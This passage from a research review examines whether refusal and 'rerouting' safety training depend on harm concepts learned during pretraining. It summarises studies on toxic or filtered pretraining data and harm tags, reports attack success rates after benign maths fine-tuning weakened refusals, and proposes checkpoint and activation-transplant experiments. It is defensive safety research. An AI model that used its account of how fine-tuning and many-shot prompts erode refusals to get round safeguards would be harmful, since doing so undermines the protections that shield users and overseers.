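Pretraining small models for this experiment would be relatively inexpensive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained a series of 1-billion-parameter models, each in under 12 hours on 16 graphics processors. But it's hard to remove judgments about harm from web text without also removing the harmful subjects they discuss. Most existing studies filter or add the harmful content itself.

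#### Adding toxic text

Li and colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus increasing amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. Models trained on more of it were better at identifying toxic statements.

The researchers also trained a linear probe on each attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. On average, the probes were only about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the model trained on none. But more heads reached high accuracy, which may matter more for steering than the average does. When the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text produced less toxic output than the model trained on none, even though they were more toxic without steering.

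Li and colleagues suggest that rare features share directions with unrelated ones. In a small artificial model, they measured each feature's overlap as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's. The overlap fell as the feature became more common in the training text. If the same is true of harm, training on text about it could make an existing harm signal overlap less with other features and so be easier to use.

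These results support the idea that pretraining affects how well a later method can use a signal, and they fit amplification well. They do not show that the clean model lacked the signal, since most of its probes were nearly as accurate. The models with more 4chan text were also trained on up to 28% more text in total, which may explain some of the improvement. Toxicity also partly depends on wording and tone, so recognising an insult is easier than recognising that someone asking about explosives intends to hurt a rival.

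#### Filtering out harmful text

The closest existing test of rerouting is in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues applied rerouting, with and without LAT, to two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters. One was pretrained on ordinary web text and the other on text without toxic and harmful passages. The filtered model was particularly easy to attack with a series of harmful examples in the prompt, but O'Brien and colleagues describe both kinds of training as effective defences.

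Rerouting apparently worked even when the model hadn't read large amounts of harmful text, which is mild evidence against the idea that rerouting depends on a harm concept learned from such text. But the filtered corpus could still contain laws, news reports and warnings, and both models had later received instruction tuning, which may also have taught them about harm. The test also compared the finished models, by which time a difference in how quickly they learned could have disappeared.

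O'Brien and colleagues' main experiment used larger models and a narrower subject. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters and filtered out the pretraining documents that contained words related to biological threats, about 8% of the total. The filtered models knew little about the subject, but could answer questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Rerouting largely prevented these answers, even in a filtered model.

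Internals-based training seems to have made these models respond to a subject that their pretraining had mostly left out. The models had received no formal instruction tuning either, so earlier refusal training cannot explain this. The result is fairly good evidence that rerouting can create part of a detector. But the models had still been trained on text about ordinary biology, and a detector of technical biology would pass the test, so the result doesn't show that rerouting built a detector of harm.

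The filtered model may also have detected that the text was unfamiliar. Rathi and Radford found evidence of this when they removed medical tokens from pretraining. Linear probes on the filtered models could still separate medical tokens from others almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model. When they trained the models to refuse medical questions, the filtered model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Yet probes on the filtered models had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford conclude that the models probably learned to separate text they had trained on from text they had not.

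A model that has never seen bomb instructions could stop on them because they are unfamiliar. This is the main confound for any experiment that filters pretraining data. To check for it, researchers could also filter out a harmless subject, such as beekeeping. If rerouting on harmful text also makes the model stop on beekeeping, the model is probably responding to unfamiliarity.

#### Labelling harmful text

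Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, came closer to changing what a model learns about harm itself. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of text, gave them the same kind of safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. This last step contained nothing harmful, but it weakened the refusals. They measured attack success afterwards:

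| Pretraining text | ASR |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten unsafe text that explains the risks | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Removing unsafe text made the model slightly easier to attack, while adding explanations and refusals made it harder. This suggests that later safety training builds on what a model learns from text about harm. But refusals and moral lessons also teach a model how to respond, so the improvement could come from better recognition of harm, stronger refusal or both.

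Another experiment used a harm tag, a special token inserted at random positions in unsafe passages. When the model wrote an answer, the software compared several continuations and discarded the half that made the tag most likely to come next. After the mathematics training, the attack success rate was about 8% when the tags had been in the pretraining text and about 30% when they had been added only during the later instruction tuning.

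If ordinary pretraining had already produced a general harm concept, instruction tuning should only have had to attach the tag to it, so the poor result is a little surprising under the coupling account. But the mathematics training could have broken the connection between the tag and the concept while leaving the concept intact. In the same study, models with ordinary and safety-focused pretraining both had attack success rates near zero before the mathematics training, so a low rate at that stage is weak evidence of how durable a defence is.

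The two tagged models also differed in more than timing. One saw tags throughout pretraining, while the other saw them only in a much smaller instruction dataset. Maini and colleagues describe the second model's pretraining as standard, so it may also have left out the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, which made a large difference without any tags. A better comparison would train both models on the same text apart from the tags, use the same number of tagged examples, and measure harm detection separately from attack success.

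### The same behaviour with different histories

Models that behave alike may have different internal signals. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model the same safety training on 1,000 examples, after first training one of them on 1,000 harmful answers. They ran this experiment on three sizes of Qwen1.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and both copies ended up with attack success rates close to zero.

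To compare the models internally, the researchers translated activations into words at four points in each answer. Their method estimates how a change in a layer's activation would affect the final activation, and uses that estimate to find the 20 vocabulary items that the layer's activation most supports. A language model then judged whether each word named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, without being told which model the words came from. For example, the method found the word "phishing" in one model while it was refusing a request for help with deception.

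The copies trained on harmful answers had slightly more of these words per list on average. The difference was largest at 4 billion parameters, at 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra word in every nine or ten lists. The difference was close to zero in the first layer and largest in the middle and later layers.

The researchers then trained both copies on the same harmful examples. The previously exposed copy became unsafe faster at first in all three model sizes, even though the two copies had behaved nearly the same before this training. Models with similarly low attack success rates can therefore differ in ways that affect later training.

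The experiment provides less evidence about whether a model recognises harm. The word "phishing" might help a model refuse, explain a danger or write a deceptive email. Yang and colleagues counted words for recognising and controlling hazards separately, and their main result concerns words for harmful goals and means. They also didn't change the activations to see whether these words affected the answers.

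The size of the difference depends on how researchers read the activations. In one training run per model size, the usual method gave differences of 0.111, 0.121 and 0.100 for the small, medium and large models. A simpler method, which treats every layer's activation as if it were the final one, gave −0.006, 0.052 and 0.035. Reading both copies with a single translation taken from the untrained starting model gave larger differences than the usual method, so the translation doesn't seem to create the whole effect.

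The two copies also had the same pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning. To help separate coupling from assembly, researchers could apply the matching procedure to models that had and had not learned about harm during pretraining. They could reroute both kinds of model until they behaved alike, then compare their combined signals and the number of examples each needed.

### Repeating the training at successive checkpoints

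Some developers release versions of a model from many points in its training. Researchers could test each version of Olmo 3 7B, for instance, for the ingredients and the combined signal. They could then run the same rerouting procedure on each version and measure how many examples the procedure needed and how well the result transferred to other kinds of harm.

If coupling is correct, rerouting should become much easier when the combined signal appears. If assembly is correct, rerouting should be easy once the model has good signals for topic and intent, even before the combined signal appears. However, a model could learn all three signals at about the same time, which would make these predictions impossible to tell apart.

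General improvement is a more serious problem, because a later version of a model learns almost everything faster. To correct for this, researchers could also train every version on the arbitrary rule about bird comparisons. Suppose an early version needs 4,000 examples for harm and 4,000 for the rule, while a later one needs 400 and 2,000. The number of examples needed for harm fell by a factor of ten. General improvement can explain a factor of two, which leaves a factor of five unexplained.

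The pruning experiments on Olmo 3 7B in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* have the same problem. Models with a stronger tendency to refuse also showed a clearer separation between harmful answers and other abilities, but the researchers acknowledge that more training of any kind might produce some of this pattern.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when models began to learn about safety. They introduced rewritten text and refusals at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, or after 60%. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout. In some versions, they also tagged harmful text.

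Starting safety training earlier in pretraining made safe and unsafe web text easier for a linear probe to separate, especially with tags, but it did not consistently make the models safer. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the hardest to attack, although the probe separated the text best in the model that started at 0%. A clearer internal harm signal apparently doesn't always make a model more resistant to attacks.

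The study's four models are a useful starting point because they share an architecture and a token budget. Rerouting each of them would show whether clearer separation makes the training easier. But the models that started on safety text earlier also saw more of it, so timing and quantity change together. Sam and colleagues note that more of this text did not always make a model safer, which suggests that quantity isn't the whole explanation. Researchers could separate timing from quantity by giving every model the same amount of safety text and changing only when it appears.

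Checkpoints from reinforcement learning may be less useful. In a preliminary test, Tsatsos found that such training had barely changed the activations of the available models. The cosine similarity between the versions before and after was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. If two versions have nearly identical activations, rerouting them is unlikely to show when a harm signal developed.

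### Transplanting early activations

Researchers can also divide one computation between the original model and the trained one. They would give the original model a disguised request and the opening of a harmful answer, save its activations after layer $k$, and put them into the trained model in place of its own:

$$\text{output} = g'_{>k}\big(f_{\le k}(x)\big).$$

Here $f_{\le k}$ is the original model's layers up to $k$, and $g'_{>k}$ is the trained model's later layers. If the trained model still stops, the original model's activations contain all the information the trained later layers need.

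The choice of layer strongly affects what a transplant can show. Zou and colleagues' adapters stop at layer 20, so a transplant after that layer leaves only original weights, and the output must match the original model's. A transplant after layer 2 leaves nearly all the adapters in place, and they could still build a detector from the words. A transplant after layer 18 leaves two adapted layers. If the model still stops, a detector built from scratch is unlikely, because two layers can do little of the computation needed to work out topic and intent.

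But two layers are easily enough to combine the ingredients, so this result would fit assembly as well as coupling. Changing only the combined signal would separate the two accounts better. In the toy model, the miners' question about storing explosives has the activation (1, 0, 0), where the entries are $c$, $i$ and $h$. Researchers could replace $h$, the combined signal, with its value from the bomb request, which gives (1, 0, 1). If the trained layers use the old combined signal, the model should then stop on the miners' question. If they combine the topic and intent themselves, it should still answer, because the intent is still 0.

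In a real model, researchers would use the direction $v$ from the erasure experiment. If $v$ is no larger for harm than for arbitrary pairs of features, the original model probably has no combined signal to move, or none that this method can find.

The main confound is that training adjusts the early and late layers together, so the trained model's late layers may fail on the original model's activations simply because those activations differ from the ones they trained with. Running the same transplant on ordinary text checks for this, because the model should still answer normally if the layers are compatible. If the reverse transplant, which puts the trained model's early activations into the original model, makes the original model refuse, then its later layers were already able to respond to a harm signal, and training supplied or strengthened that signal.

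Minder and colleagues did something similar when they added features to the base Gemma model's activations and fed them into the chat version. With a rerouted model, researchers could take a single harmful answer and add topic, intent and the combined signal one at a time until the model stopped.
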